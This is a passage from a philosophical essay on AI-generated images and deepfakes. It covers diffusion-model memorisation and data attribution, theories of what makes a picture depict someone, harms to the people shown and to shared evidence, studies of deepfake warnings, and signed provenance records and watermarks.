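Large models can copy too if a picture appears many times in the training data. Majhi and Bagchi tested 61 pictures that earlier researchers had identified as memorised by Stable Diffusion 1.4, and confirmed 36 of them with a procedure that allows about 5% false positives. This doesn't show how common copying is, because all 61 were already thought to be memorised. The model dates from 2022, and exact copying is much rarer in newer models whose makers removed duplicates from the training data, according to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026). *Finding DoRI* (2025) says this is why researchers could not run comparable studies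 on newer models. It also found that some methods of suppressing a memorised picture leave it in the model, and that a specially altered prompt can still reproduce it.

Most outputs aren't copies. For these, researchers ask what would happen if some of the training pictures had been missing. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) studied 110 images from a model trained on about 100,000 captioned photographs. For each image, they ranked the training photographs by influence, removed the top ones, retrained the model from scratch and generated the image again with the same prompt and noise. They then scored how similar the old and new images were, with 1 meaning identical.

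Removing 500 photographs at random gave a score of 0.79, so retraining changes the image somewhat in any case. Removing the 500 that their most accurate method ranked highest gave 0.72, and removing the top 4,000 gave 0.58. An image can therefore depend noticeably on half a percent of the training data, which is still hundreds of photographs. It is important to compare the images themselves because removing a photograph can change a model's measured error without changing what it generates, as *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. Wang and colleagues couldn't repeat the retraining on Stable Diffusion because it would have required too much computation.

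Dai and Gifford avoided retraining by building each generator out of 22 or 24 smaller models, each trained on about half of the data. To remove a celebrity, they switched off every model trained on that celebrity's photographs and generated the image again from the same noise. Their largest experiments with faces used 162,770 photographs of 8,192 celebrities. As the training sets grew, removing any one source made less difference. For one generated face, removing each source in turn never made a perceptible change. They also found generated digits that closely matched a training picture but hardly changed when that picture was removed, so resemblance is poor evidence of influence.

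Dai and Gifford's experiments don't show that Magnus is wrong about Lincoln's nose. The experiments removed one source at a time and used generators that didn't respond to names. The result of a landslide election depends on the votes, even though no single vote changes it. Similarly, removing any one photograph of Lincoln might not change a generated image of him, but if he had lost his nose as a boy, every photograph would have been different.

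Invented faces, by contrast, depend very little on any one real person. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces. Starting from the same noise, they generated similar faces that appeared in neither set and differed mainly in fine detail. So someone could replace every person in the training data and still get nearly the same face. Some of this similarity may come from the noise. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) reports very similar images even from two models trained on 500 pictures each, as long as both received the same noise throughout.

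The fine detail in a generated face may still come from particular people. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained models on separate sets of 1,024 small greyscale images of faces. Early in training, the models produced nearly identical faces from the same noise. Later, each model's faces became more like those in its own training set, without copying them exactly. This change began before the point at which engineers usually stop training. Garnier-Brun and colleagues think models first learn the broad structure of faces, which any large sample would teach, and later pick up finer features from the individual pictures in their training set. Their models were tiny, so this may not apply to a generator trained on billions of pictures.

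The chance lookalike raises the opposite problem, since a woman who finds her double among invented faces may suspect that the model used her photographs. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) show why resemblance alone doesn't settle whether it did. The usual check is to find the closest real photograph and see whether face-recognition software counts the two as the same person. By that check, every face in several synthetic collections matched someone in a set of 494,000 real photographs that their generators had never used. Such matches are expected, because the software's threshold accepted about one in a thousand pairs of different people. At that rate, a search through 494,000 photographs should turn up hundreds of false matches for an average face.

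Borsukiewicz and colleagues instead asked whether the synthetic faces were closer to real people than real people are to each other. Three of the nine collections they examined stayed too close to real individuals, but most synthetic images drew on several people. The woman could be right about her photographs, but she would need to know what was in the training data to tell.

### Photographs with generated parts

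Ordinary photographs don't depend on their subjects in every respect either. Millière explains that Walton considered a picture made by combining two negatives transparent to each original scene but not to the combined scene, and an overexposed photograph less transparent than a well-exposed one.

Filters can weaken a picture's link to the person photographed in two ways. Magnus notes that when people choose a filter because of what they believe they are photographing, the picture takes on some of the human quality of an illustration. An automatic beauty filter is entirely mechanical and involves no such belief. But if it smooths away every wrinkle, the picture no longer depends on the person's skin, because it will look the same whether or not she has wrinkles.

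Phone cameras have a similar effect when they sharpen a coarse picture with learned detail. In Millière's example, the sharpened picture comes strikingly close to the true sharp one without matching it, and he points out that such software can sometimes recover real details that nobody could see in the raw data. Suppose the woman in the flat has a small mole. If the mole slightly darkened the sensor's reading, the software may restore it. Otherwise, the picture would have been the same without the mole, and whatever appears in that spot comes from pictures of other people's skin. So if the room was dark, the way her skin looks in the secret photograph may depend on her less than a film star's generated nose depends on the film star.

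Millière concludes that recorded and synthetic pictures increasingly lie on a continuum. This is plausible for details such as noses and skin, but much less so for events. However much texture the phone invents, it would not have produced this picture if she had gone out that evening, whereas all the generated pictures would have been the same. The edited photograph depends on a real occasion, perhaps a cousin's wedding where someone took the original, but she was dressed when it was taken.

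## What makes a synthetic image a picture of someone

The edited photograph depicts the woman undressing, which never happened, even though it was made from a photograph taken at a cousin's wedding. So a picture can depict something other than what it depends on. To depict something is to represent it in a picture, not merely to look like it. Depiction matters here because the natural complaint about a synthetic image starts with "that's a picture of me", which isn't obviously true of some of the eight images.

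### Why a likeness isn't enough

Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, and denied that the ant had depicted him. The ant isn't trying to draw anything, and only the resemblance connects its line to Churchill. Blumson's *Depiction and Intention* repeats Putnam's parallel case about words. If the track had happened to spell "Churchill wins", the ant would not have told anyone that Churchill wins.

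The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) sets out the philosopher Nelson Goodman's more general reasons why resemblance isn't enough to make something a picture of someone. A duke resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, but he isn't a picture of it. A good copy of the portrait also looks more like the original canvas than like the duke, but it usually depicts the duke. Similarly, if the woman in the flat has an identical twin in another city, the secret photograph looks just as much like the twin, but it is still a photograph of the woman in the flat.

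Resemblance may explain only part of what makes an image a picture of someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Hyman distinguishes how a picture presents someone from whom it portrays. One portrait of Tolstoy can show a dark-haired man sitting, and another a grey-haired man standing. Hyman thinks resemblances in shape and colour explain why each portrait shows a man of that description, but not why both men are Tolstoy.

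### The standard of correctness

Richard Wollheim thought that to understand a picture, we have to see its subject in it. He called this seeing-in, and it involves being aware of a flat surface while also making out something in front of or behind something else. But we can also see people in a picture whom it doesn't depict. In *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, Newall says he can see a friend's face in a portrait by Pontormo, though the painting depicts the Florentine nobleman who sat for it. Terrone recounts in *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction* that Wollheim, after watching too many old films, saw the actor Charles Laughton in Holbein's portrait of Henry VIII.

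We therefore need a standard for which of the things we can see in a picture it depicts. Wollheim called this the standard of correctness and thought the maker's intention sets it. On his account, a surface depicts a person if and only if viewers can see that person in it and its maker intends them to. Holbein intended viewers to see Henry in his portrait, so anyone who sees Laughton has misunderstood it. A stain on a wall depicts nothing, because nobody intended viewers to see anything in it.

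Photographs don't fit this account well, because a snapshot depicts a relative who appears in the frame even if the photographer never meant to include him. Much like Scruton, most philosophers therefore hold that intention determines what a painting depicts, while causal history determines what a photograph depicts.

Hopkins tried to avoid the split by appealing to the camera's designer, who intended it to depict whatever it was pointed at. Newall replies that hardly anyone has read Daguerre's patent for the daguerreotype, yet children everywhere can understand a snapshot. If Daguerre had meant cameras to depict only what their operators wanted, we would still read accidental photographs as we do now. Blumson imagines a camera with no designer, formed when bits of matter collide in space. He still keeps the intention standard, and accepts that the camera's pictures don't depict anything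 and represent their subjects only as footprints represent feet.

Dominic Lopes proposes that a picture of either kind depicts the source of the information in it. This works for photographs and ordinary portraits. Newall objects that Michelangelo probably based the Libyan Sibyl, a prophetess on the Sistine Chapel ceiling, on drawings of a male model. We can perhaps still see the man's build in the fresco, but it would be absurd to say the fresco depicts him.

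Newall's own rule is that the standard for a picture depends on what information its way of being made can reliably convey about its subject. Painters invent, flatter and leave things out, so a painting reliably conveys only what the painter means to convey, while a camera reliably conveys what was in front of it. The rule gives the usual verdict for each kind of picture and explains why the verdicts differ. However, Newall sets aside digitally manipulated pictures, which are the ones at issue here.

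### Pierini's argument that deepfakes are like paintings

Pierini (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and depiction* that a deepfake shows a particular person only if its maker meant it to, because people who make deepfakes control the result in much the same way as people who draw and paint. Pierini extends the claim to pictures that generators such as DALL-E make from written prompts.

Pierini concludes that deepfakes are a form of communication rather than evidence. A genuine video of a politician taking a bribe gives viewers access to the event. A deepfake of the same scene conveys only what its maker wants to get across, and viewers have to work that out from what they assume about the maker, as they would with a sentence or a cartoon. One of Pierini's examples is the video in which the comedian Jordan Peele speaks through Barack Obama's face. Viewers who know what Peele is doing have no trouble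 understanding it. The danger is that people can no longer tell whether to treat a realistic picture as evidence or as communication, and may mistake a message for a record. Hyska, in *The politics of past and future*, draws a similar contrast and argues that synthetic media reduce our ability to show each other things, even if they give us more ways to tell each other things.

The conclusion about evidence is right for the event in the picture, but it doesn't depend on the maker's intention. What a picture depicts and what it is evidence of are separate matters. Several doctors have used Rembrandt's *Bathsheba* to diagnose his model, Hendrickje Stoffels, with breast cancer or an infection. Newall thinks Rembrandt may have recorded the shape of a tumour without knowing it, in which case the painting carries information about a tumour that it doesn't depict. Similarly, the edited photograph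 is good evidence of what the woman's nose looks like, but no evidence that she undressed. Its causal history establishes both points, whatever its maker intended.

Pierini's premise about control also holds better for some methods than for others. Someone who spends a week fitting an actor's face onto a double makes many of the choices a painter makes. Magnus chose only Lincoln and the funny hat, and left the rest of the image to the software.

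### Masotti's counterexamples and three ways out

Masotti (2026), in *Depiction and synthetic images*, argues that generated images are strong counterexamples to the intention standard. Suppose a child asks a generator for an old scientist with wild white hair and gets Albert Einstein, whom she has never heard of. She didn't intend anyone to see Einstein in the picture, so by Wollheim's test it doesn't depict him, though most people would say it does. The case also differs from the ant's Churchill, because the model produced that face after training on many photographs of Einstein.

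*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) examines what the image generator Midjourney produces from unrecognized words. Midjourney always returns something, and often returns nearly the same pictures for many unrelated prompts. An unrecognized word for a food can produce an image that looks like a woman. The user wanted a dish, so nobody intended viewers to see a woman. If a picture depicts only what someone intended viewers to see in it, this one doesn't depict a woman, let alone a particular one.

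Masotti considers three ways out and thinks that none is satisfactory.

One option is to give up the requirement of intention. If likeness alone is enough, the ant and the twins are counterexamples again. Causal history handles the Einstein case better, but an invented face also has a causal history, which runs through photographs of a huge number of people, and it doesn't depict all of them. Newall's rule might help, since it concerns what a method reliably conveys, but that depends on how we describe the method. "Typing a much-photographed actor's name into this model" is a fairly reliable way to learn about that actor's face, but "asking a generator for a picture" isn't a reliable way to learn about anyone's, and Newall's rule doesn't specify which description to use. Masotti holds that synthetic images add serious counterexamples to the older problems of theories without intention.

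Another option is to keep the intention requirement but change whose intention counts, or what kind of intention. Blumson allows a broad range of intentions even for ordinary pictures. On his view, an artist who finds a piece of driftwood and displays it so that it looks like a spade has made it a depiction of a spade, and in other cases the intention may belong to a curator or to the chemist who develops a film. For the child's picture there are several candidates, but none is convincing. The engineers wanted the model to follow prompts, but had no intentions about Einstein. The photographers who took the training pictures meant to show Einstein, but not in this picture. The child could adopt the picture by keeping it and showing it to her friends, but as far as she knew, she still wouldn't be showing them Einstein. If her father walked in and recognised Einstein, it would be odd for the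 picture to begin depicting him at that moment. Masotti also doubts that revised intention accounts are plausible.

The remaining option is that synthetic images don't depict anything. Magnus came close to this in his first blog post on the subject, *Can AI let me see Karl Marx* (2022), where he suggested that a photograph is of Marx, a painting is about him and a generated image merely resembles him. Later that year, in *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx*, he wrote that he hadn't been very happy with this answer. Masotti grants that this option avoids the counterexamples, but says that it has counterintuitive implications, including for our ethical practices. On this view, a man who types a film star's name and asks for pornography has not made a picture of her, although he would have if he had drawn her in pencil.

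I find it hard to believe.

 That is roughly what the film star would say to a philosopher who told her so, and most people would take her side.

### The accounts applied

The accounts agree about some outputs and disagree about others. In each row below, the question is whether the picture depicts the woman.

| Picture | Maker's intention (Wollheim) | Source of the information (Lopes) | What the method reliably conveys (Newall) |
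|---|---|---|---|
| Her name alone, if she is famous | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Her name alone, if the result is a stranger | No | No | No |
| Chance lookalike | No | No | No |
| Lookalike that a user picks because it looks like her | Yes | Arguably | Probably |
| Her photograph turned into a fantasy queen who still has her face | No | Yes | Probably |
| Near copy of a training photograph of her that nobody asked for | No | Yes | Depends how we describe the method |

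The easiest case is a prompt with a famous woman's name, because the user means her, her photographs supply the face and viewers can see her in the result. If a private woman's name produces a stranger's face, the user's intention isn't enough to make it a picture of her. In a similar example from Blumson, a deluded man scribbles on a page and believes he has drawn a landscape in Tibet, but the scribble doesn't depict it, even though he meant it to.

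The fantasy queen shows the problem with letting the maker's intention alone decide whom a picture is of. A user bases the queen on a stranger's photograph from the internet, much as Michelangelo used his model, and the stranger's friends recognise her at once. By the intention standard, he can truthfully say that the picture isn't of her, which seems too convenient for him. The unrequested copy is a worse problem for the standard, because the image may be almost identical to a real photograph of someone, and the user may not know that person exists.

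### The chance lookalike

None of the three accounts treats the chance lookalike as a picture of the woman in the flat, because the man who generated it didn't have her in mind and no information about her reached the file. The image still depicts a woman. Terrone separates the part of the standard that determines what kind of thing a picture shows from the part that determines which individual it shows. Viewers can understand Renoir's *Bal du moulin de la Galette* without knowing who the dancers are, and they can see that the generated image shows a woman without finding a real person behind it.

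Terrone also argues that a picture consists of its marked surface and its standard of correctness. On that view, the secret photograph and the lookalike are two different pictures, even though their files are identical. A neighbour who opens the lookalike and sees the woman from upstairs makes the same mistake Wollheim made with Laughton.

The file may still come to depict her later. Suppose the neighbour posts it to the building's group chat with her name under it. If finders' intentions count, as they do for Blumson's driftwood, it now depicts her. Newall imagines a society in which photographers take pictures at random, file them by what they look like, and choose and title one when they need a picture of something. He thinks no real community would treat photographs this way, because they would then be useless as records. But people already use image generators in much this way, making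 twenty pictures, keeping the one that looks right and adding a caption.

A user can also set out to find a likeness instead of getting one by chance. A man who wants a picture of a colleague absent from the model's training data might generate images of invented women until one looks like her. Her appearance still affects which image he keeps, because he knows what she looks like. His picture depicts her for the same reason that a painting from memory would, even though it may be identical to a file that another man got by accident.

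### Complaints about pictures that aren't of you

The lookalike can harm the woman whether or not it depicts her. For example, her employer might dismiss her over it without considering whether it does. Crippen argues in *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* that the harm deepfakes do depends significantly on people mistaking them for photographs, and people can mistake the lookalike for a photograph as easily as any other picture.

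It is harder to say whether anyone has wronged her, but the twin is a useful comparison. If the twin sells erotic photographs of herself, the woman in the flat may lose her job over them. That is bad luck, and it would be a lot to ask the twin to give up her work because of her sister's face. But if a man who knows which sister is which posts the photographs under the name of the woman in the flat, he wrongs her, because he uses pictures that don't depict her to tell people something false and damaging about her.

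The same reasoning applies to the chance lookalike. The man who generated the picture did nothing to the woman it resembles while he didn't know she existed. If she writes to explain how the picture is affecting her, and he leaves it up without even a note that the woman in it is invented, she has a fair complaint. Her complaint is stronger than one against her twin would be, because he can easily take the picture down and it doesn't show his own face. None of this requires the picture to be of her, and a statute based on whether people can identify her needn't require it either.

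Depiction seems more important when nobody else sees the file. Suppose one man asks for a picture of a film star, by name, undressing and keeps it in a private folder. Another asks for a picture of an invented woman, gets the same image by chance and never learns whom it resembles. If the film star found out about both, she could reasonably object to what the first man did, but it is hard to see what she could hold against the second. Cavedon-Taylor describes deepfakes as made with the aim of producing media of a particular person, so the second man's picture isn't a deepfake in that sense.

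Even here, she may not need a theory of depiction. She can say that the first man set out to make a sexual picture of her and that the result looks exactly like her. Both statements are true even if Masotti's third option is right and the picture depicts nobody. That option is therefore less of an ethical problem than it first appears, although she would have to give up the simplest form of her complaint, which is that the picture is of her.

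## Harm to viewers and to shared evidence

A picture can harm its viewers as well as the person in it. When a neighbour opens the chance lookalike and concludes that the woman upstairs undressed in front of a camera, he comes away with a false belief about her, and he may pass it on. This is the harm that most obviously seems to depend on how an image looks, because a cartoon of the same scene would not have fooled him.

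The secret photograph looks exactly the same, though, and it doesn't deceive him, because what he concludes from it is true. So appearance alone can't explain the deception. The lookalike misleads because it looks like the record of an event, but no such event helped to produce it. The picture's link to the event matters more than its link to the person, since the edited photograph contains her real face and misleads him just as badly. A picture can also mislead without showing anyone recognisable. A generated picture of an invented family on the roof of a flooded house can persuade people to send money to a swindler, and so can a real photograph of an old flood with a false date under it.

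Fakes can also leave people knowing less without giving them any false beliefs. Harris explains in *Real Fakes* that fakes can stop people from believing the truth, and can interfere with knowledge even when people still believe the truth. Hyska mentions Taylor Matthews's comparison to a well-known puzzle about knowledge, in which a driver passes through a county full of painted barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. The driver is right that it is a barn, but only by luck. Someone who watches the one genuine video among many fakes may also be right only by luck.

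### Recordings as a check on what people say

Most of what people know about public events comes from what other people tell them. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings help keep these accounts honest. Sometimes a recording directly corrects a false account. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his office revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. In 2018 a Japanese finance official, Junichi Fukuda, denied sexually harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone, and he soon resigned.

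Rini thinks a less visible effect matters more. People who know that a phone may have recorded what happened have a reason to be truthful and careful, even if they aren't honest by nature. In 2017 Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, but produced none. Many observers trusted Comey more because he had given his account knowing that tapes might exist. Rini limits the claim to public events, because few people expect to be recorded at home.

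Convincing fakes weaken both effects. Rini worries less that people will believe the fakes than that they will stop believing recordings. A politician caught on tape can say that someone faked the recording, and may be right. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend", and it doesn't require a fake to exist. In late 2018 President Ali Bongo of Gabon, who had suffered a stroke, appeared in a video that some opponents took for a deepfake. The video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. Rini expects that after enough disputes like this, people will treat recordings as they treat paintings, which are only as reliable as the people who make them.

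The obvious objection is that testimony has survived more than a century of faked photographs. Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for photographs of fairies in 1920, and Stalin's retouchers removed one comrade after another from the same group portrait. Rini replies that video with sound grips people more than stills do, and that software can make enough fakes that people give up trying to sort true from false. Software can also produce a second fake to corroborate the first. When Trump's campaign denied in 2016 that its manager had grabbed a reporter, journalists found two videos from different angles, which settled the matter because nobody could have faked both overnight.

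Rini's last reply matters most for still pictures. It holds that photographs kept some of their authority after Photoshop because people could check them against video. For example, when a 2019 photograph seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist who suspected it was doctored went looking for the footage. If Rini is right, still photographs had lost much of their independent authority before image generators existed, and synthetic stills do more damage now partly because people can also suspect the video that used to expose them.

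### How fakes weaken a genuine recording

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, gives a more exact account of the loss. He draws on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's view, summarised in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, that a signal carries information when it changes how probable something is. For Fallis, a video R carries the information that an event S happened if R is more likely when S happened than when it didn't, or P(R | S) > P(R | not S). The bigger the difference, the more information the video carries. Cavedon-Taylor retells Fallis's comparison with coral snakes, whose stripes signal that they are venomous. If harmless king snakes with similar stripes multiply, a predator learns less from the stripes, even though the coral snakes haven't changed.

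An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose you think it equally likely that a minister did or didn't take a bribe. If he did, the chance that a video of it would reach you is 0.9. If he didn't, the chance that a convincing fake would reach you used to be 0.01 and is now 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he took the bribe, given that you have seen a video of it, is

P(S | R) = P(R | S)P(S) / [P(R | S)P(S) + P(R | not S)P(not S)]

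This is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.005), or about 0.989, when fakes are rare, and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75, when they are common. We can measure the information in bits by dividing the new probability by the old one and taking the base-2 logarithm. Here, one bit would take you from an even chance to certainty.

| Invented example | Fakes rare | Fakes common |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a video if he took the bribe | 0.9 | 0.9 |
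| Chance of a video if he didn't | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Probability that he did, given a video | 0.989 | 0.75 |
| Information the video carries | 0.98 bits | 0.58 bits |

The video is still evidence, but a juror who would have convicted on the first figure should hesitate at the second. The video loses more of its value as evidence when the event was unlikely to begin with. If you had thought there was only a 10% chance that the minister was corrupt, the video would once have raised this to 91%, but now it would raise it to 25%. Recordings matter most in such cases, because few people would otherwise believe what they show.

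How convincing a fake looks affects the calculation because the figure of 0.3 counts only fakes that you can't tell from real videos. If you could spot two thirds of them without rejecting any genuine videos, the figure would fall to 0.1 and the probability would rise again, from 0.75 to 0.9. A cartoon of the minister taking the bribe doesn't change the figure, because you can tell it from a real video.

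### Can trust survive?

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that fakes reduce the information in photographs and videos but deny that the threat is serious. They point out that animals cheat too, yet animal signals usually remain reliable. Parent birds and their chicks, for example, both benefit when the chicks beg only if they are hungry. Some signals are hard to fake because of how the animal's body works. Funnel-web spiders settle fights by vibrating the web, and a light spider can't vibrate it like a heavy one. Other signals, such as a peacock's tail, take more resources than a weak animal has, and some species punish cheats.

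They find similar protections in photography. A buyer and an honest seller both want the picture in an online listing to show what the goods look like. Cameras work automatically, which limits how much the photographer can interfere. Faking a picture has usually required more skill and time than taking a real one, and newspapers and scientific journals punish contributors who fake them.

The argument that convincing fakes are hard to make is much weaker now than it was in 2022, when Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote that a convincing deepfake took a graphics processor, editing skills and a lot of good footage. Now someone can upload one photograph and ask for another of the same person. Atencia-Linares and Artiga accepted that viewers might learn to ignore photographs if faking one became as easy as taking one. The fact that cameras work automatically doesn't help much either when a viewer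 can't tell whether anyone used a camera. The remaining arguments, about shared interests and punishment, depend on the people who circulate pictures.

They also argue that it can make sense to trust pictures in general even if most are fake, provided the fakes do viewers little harm, as with pictures of cats doing funny things. Similarly, a bee may do well to keep visiting flowers when most are empty, if it loses little at an empty flower and gains a lot from a full one. This is a reasonable way to decide what a viewer should do, but it considers only harm to the viewer. A woman could lose her job because someone wrongly believes a sexual picture of her, even if the mistake does that person no harm.

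Atencia-Linares and Artiga also expect fakes to be self-limiting, because a fake works only while people trust the real thing. This applies to a swindler, who needs his victims to believe him, but less to a government that wants its citizens to give up on finding out what happened. Rini points out that such a government gains when people trust nothing. Some fakes also work without being believed. Rini quotes a Russian internet user who asked in 2018 for a fake sex video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov and predicted that everyone would know it was fake but that it would ruin him anyway.

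Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, thinks deepfakes look much less alarming once we notice how far trust in recordings already depends on social norms. He finds precedents in the long history of photographic fakery, and Crippen likewise stresses that scepticism about photographs is much older than deepfakes. As Hyska reports the argument, Habgood-Coote denies that video was ever a special check that worked without norms, because every technology relies on a community that enforces standards for its use. On this view, deepfakes can't cause a crisis by removing such a check, because it never existed.

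Hyska answers that video did have its own advantage, because even if everyone had abandoned the norms in 2005, a convincing fake video would have been much harder to make than a fake photograph. This seems right, and it also exposes a weakness in relying on punishment. An editor can dismiss a photographer for faking a picture only if someone finds out, and in the past the evidence often came from another recording.

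Hyska's own concern is with people who want to convince others. Telling someone something means asking them to believe it because you want them to, while showing it gives them evidence they can accept without trusting you. In an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, and she needn't trust Herod to conclude that John is dead. Photographs used to work this way. Hyska argues that showing a picture has now become a way of telling, because an audience that distrusts you will suspect that the picture is generated, and an audience that accepts it as a photograph does so out of trust in you.

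Hyska thinks this loss matters even when the audience would have believed you anyway. Suppose you want a shop owner to help you campaign against a corrupt politician who could refuse her a licence. You have seen a secret video of his crimes, but she has only your word. She may be right to trust you, but she is taking a risk on evidence that you control. Showing her the video used to put you both on a more equal footing.

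Hyska's conclusion is a little too strong. A single picture may add little to the word of the person sharing it, but ten pictures from people who don't know each other can still show a viewer something, because they are unlikely to have all faked the same scene. So people can still show each other things with photographs, but they need more photographs or an independent way to check where they came from.

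### What happens when viewers know

These harms would matter much less if viewers could reliably spot fakes. Kramer and colleagues' viewers did no better than chance with still portraits, though Kim and colleagues' practised viewers did much better. Viewers can also do badly with videos. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a real and a fake version of the same one-minute video and asked people to rate whether it was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). Without a warning, viewers gave the fake an average rating of 0.27 and the real one 0.33.

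Their main question was whether a fake still influences people who know it is fake. The video seemed to be secret footage of a fictional official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. Some viewers first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, and others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt on a similar scale, with 0 marked "impossible to say".

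In the first experiment, with 175 people, those who watched the flagged deepfake rated his guilt at 0.87 on average, against −0.40 in the control group, a difference of almost one standard deviation (d = 0.96). The second experiment had 275 people and more conditions, and its control group averaged −0.29.

| Average guilt rating | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
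| Fake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed most of the fake's influence but left more than a third. The difference from the control group was d = 0.60, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 1.05) because each group had only about 40 people. The fake had some influence even on viewers who said they believed the warning. The general warning reduced the fake's influence about as much, but it also lowered belief in the real confession (d = 0.60), the damage to genuine evidence that Rini feared.

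In the third experiment, 223 people watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating a burger. Viewers of the flagged deepfake were less sure that she had eaten it than viewers of the real video without a warning (1.04 versus 2.00, d = 0.53), but on average they still leaned towards believing it. No group watched a version without the confession, so this result is weaker evidence of how much influence the fake kept.

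All of these people were judging characters in a story. A viewer with no other information about John Carter may assume that the confession is part of the plot, regardless of who made the video. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that this framing could explain part of the effect.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested a false accusation rather than a false confession. In their first experiment, 1,250 people in Britain read about an invented hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably fake reduced the politician's guilt scores, accounting for about 13% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained (partial η² = 0.126). Warned viewers still gave higher guilt scores than people who had seen no video.

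The scoring may exaggerate how much the video still influenced warned viewers. Half of each score came from written answers. A participant who wrote that there were unconfirmed claims about a politician got the middle mark, and one who never mentioned him got the lowest. Participants who hadn't seen the video had little reason to mention him as the culprit, so a warned viewer who reported the accusation but doubted it would look more convinced than they were.

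It is also unclear how much of a video's influence comes from how it looks. In an experiment with 443 people, *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared homemade deepfakes about invented political scandals with synthetic audio and plain text. The deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases cut people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they weren't consistently more effective than the text. Spearing and colleagues note that written misinformation often keeps influencing people after a clear correction. The influence that remains after a warning may therefore come more from a vivid accusation than from a realistic picture of it.

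These experiments support warnings, but they don't support the assumption behind many labelling laws that a label is enough. They also show that a warning has to be about the particular picture, which requires somebody to know where that picture came from.

### Signed records and watermarks

A signed provenance record is a history of an image, attached to its file. When a suitable camera takes a picture, it calculates a short code from the pixels. The code would be different if even one pixel changed. The camera uses a secret key to sign the code, usually along with details such as the time and the type of device. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is valid and that the picture hasn't changed since. Editing software can add signed entries, for example to record that someone cropped the picture or generated a new background, and image generators can sign their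 output as synthetic. The best-known standard for such records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that develops it.

A watermark is part of the picture itself. The generator changes many pixels in a secret pattern, too slightly for anyone to see. A detector that knows the pattern tests whether a picture fits it more closely than chance would explain. Because the pattern covers the whole picture, it can survive a screenshot or moderate compression, which a signed record often doesn't. Lowering the detector's threshold for a match catches more generated pictures but also flags more real photographs.

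Neither camera signatures nor watermarks certify that a picture is true. If someone uses a signing camera to photograph a generated picture on a screen, the camera will produce a valid record, because the photograph of the screen is real. A watermark shows that a particular generator was probably involved, but it may not reveal whether the generator invented the whole scene or only removed a lamp post.

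Missing marks are harder to interpret than valid ones. Many websites strip the attached record when someone uploads a file, usually without meaning to deceive anyone. A picture without a watermark may be a photograph, or it may come from a generator that doesn't add one. Someone who runs an openly available generator on their own computer can often switch the watermark off, and heavy editing can destroy it. So a missing watermark is very weak evidence that a picture is real.

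A missing signature is more suspicious when more genuine recordings are signed. In the example of the invented minister, with an even chance of guilt and common fakes, suppose that half of genuine videos now carry a valid signature and hardly any fakes do. If he is guilty, the 0.9 chance of a video splits into 0.45 for a signed one and 0.45 for an unsigned one. If he is innocent, the 0.3 chance splits into 0.005 and 0.295. A signed video then raises the probability of guilt to 0.989, as any video did before fakes were common. An unsigned video raises it only to 0.60, compared with 0.75 for any video before signing began. If eight in nine genuine videos were signed, an unsigned video would lower the probability of guilt from 0.5 to 0.25, so it would be evidence of innocence.

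The system therefore puts people whose cameras don't sign their pictures at a disadvantage. Rini notes that phone videos have helped Black Americans prove police brutality to a public that didn't believe them. A witness with an old phone, or one who removes the record because it might identify her, would lose some of that power. Hyska mentions another proposal, in which people who fear deepfakes would keep a tamper-proof log of where they have been. The log could prove that they weren't where a deepfake shows them, but they would have to track themselves constantly.

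Where signed records work, they can restore some of what Hyska thinks we are losing. The shop owner could check the signature on the politician's video herself instead of relying on your honesty, though she would have to trust that the camera's maker had kept its keys safe. Knowing a picture's origin is therefore a partial remedy for deception, and it works without changing how the picture looks.

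A record of how an image was made would help the woman in the flat much less. Her employer would have no reason to think she had posed for the lookalike if it carried a record of how the man generated it. But if the hidden camera signed its files, everyone who received the secret photograph would know from the record that it really was her.

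## The case for appearance: harm to the people shown

When a generated image resembles a real woman by chance, a signed record of how it was made might save her job. But her colleagues have still seen what looks like her undressing, and she has to keep working with them. The obvious explanation for her trouble is that the picture looks like her. The way it was made can hardly explain it, because the man who generated it took nothing from her.

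Someone who thinks that appearance grounds the harm can argue like this:

1. An image harms the person shown through what its viewers see, believe, feel and do.
2. What viewers see, believe, feel and do depends on how the image looks.
3. So two images that look alike harm the person alike, whatever their history.

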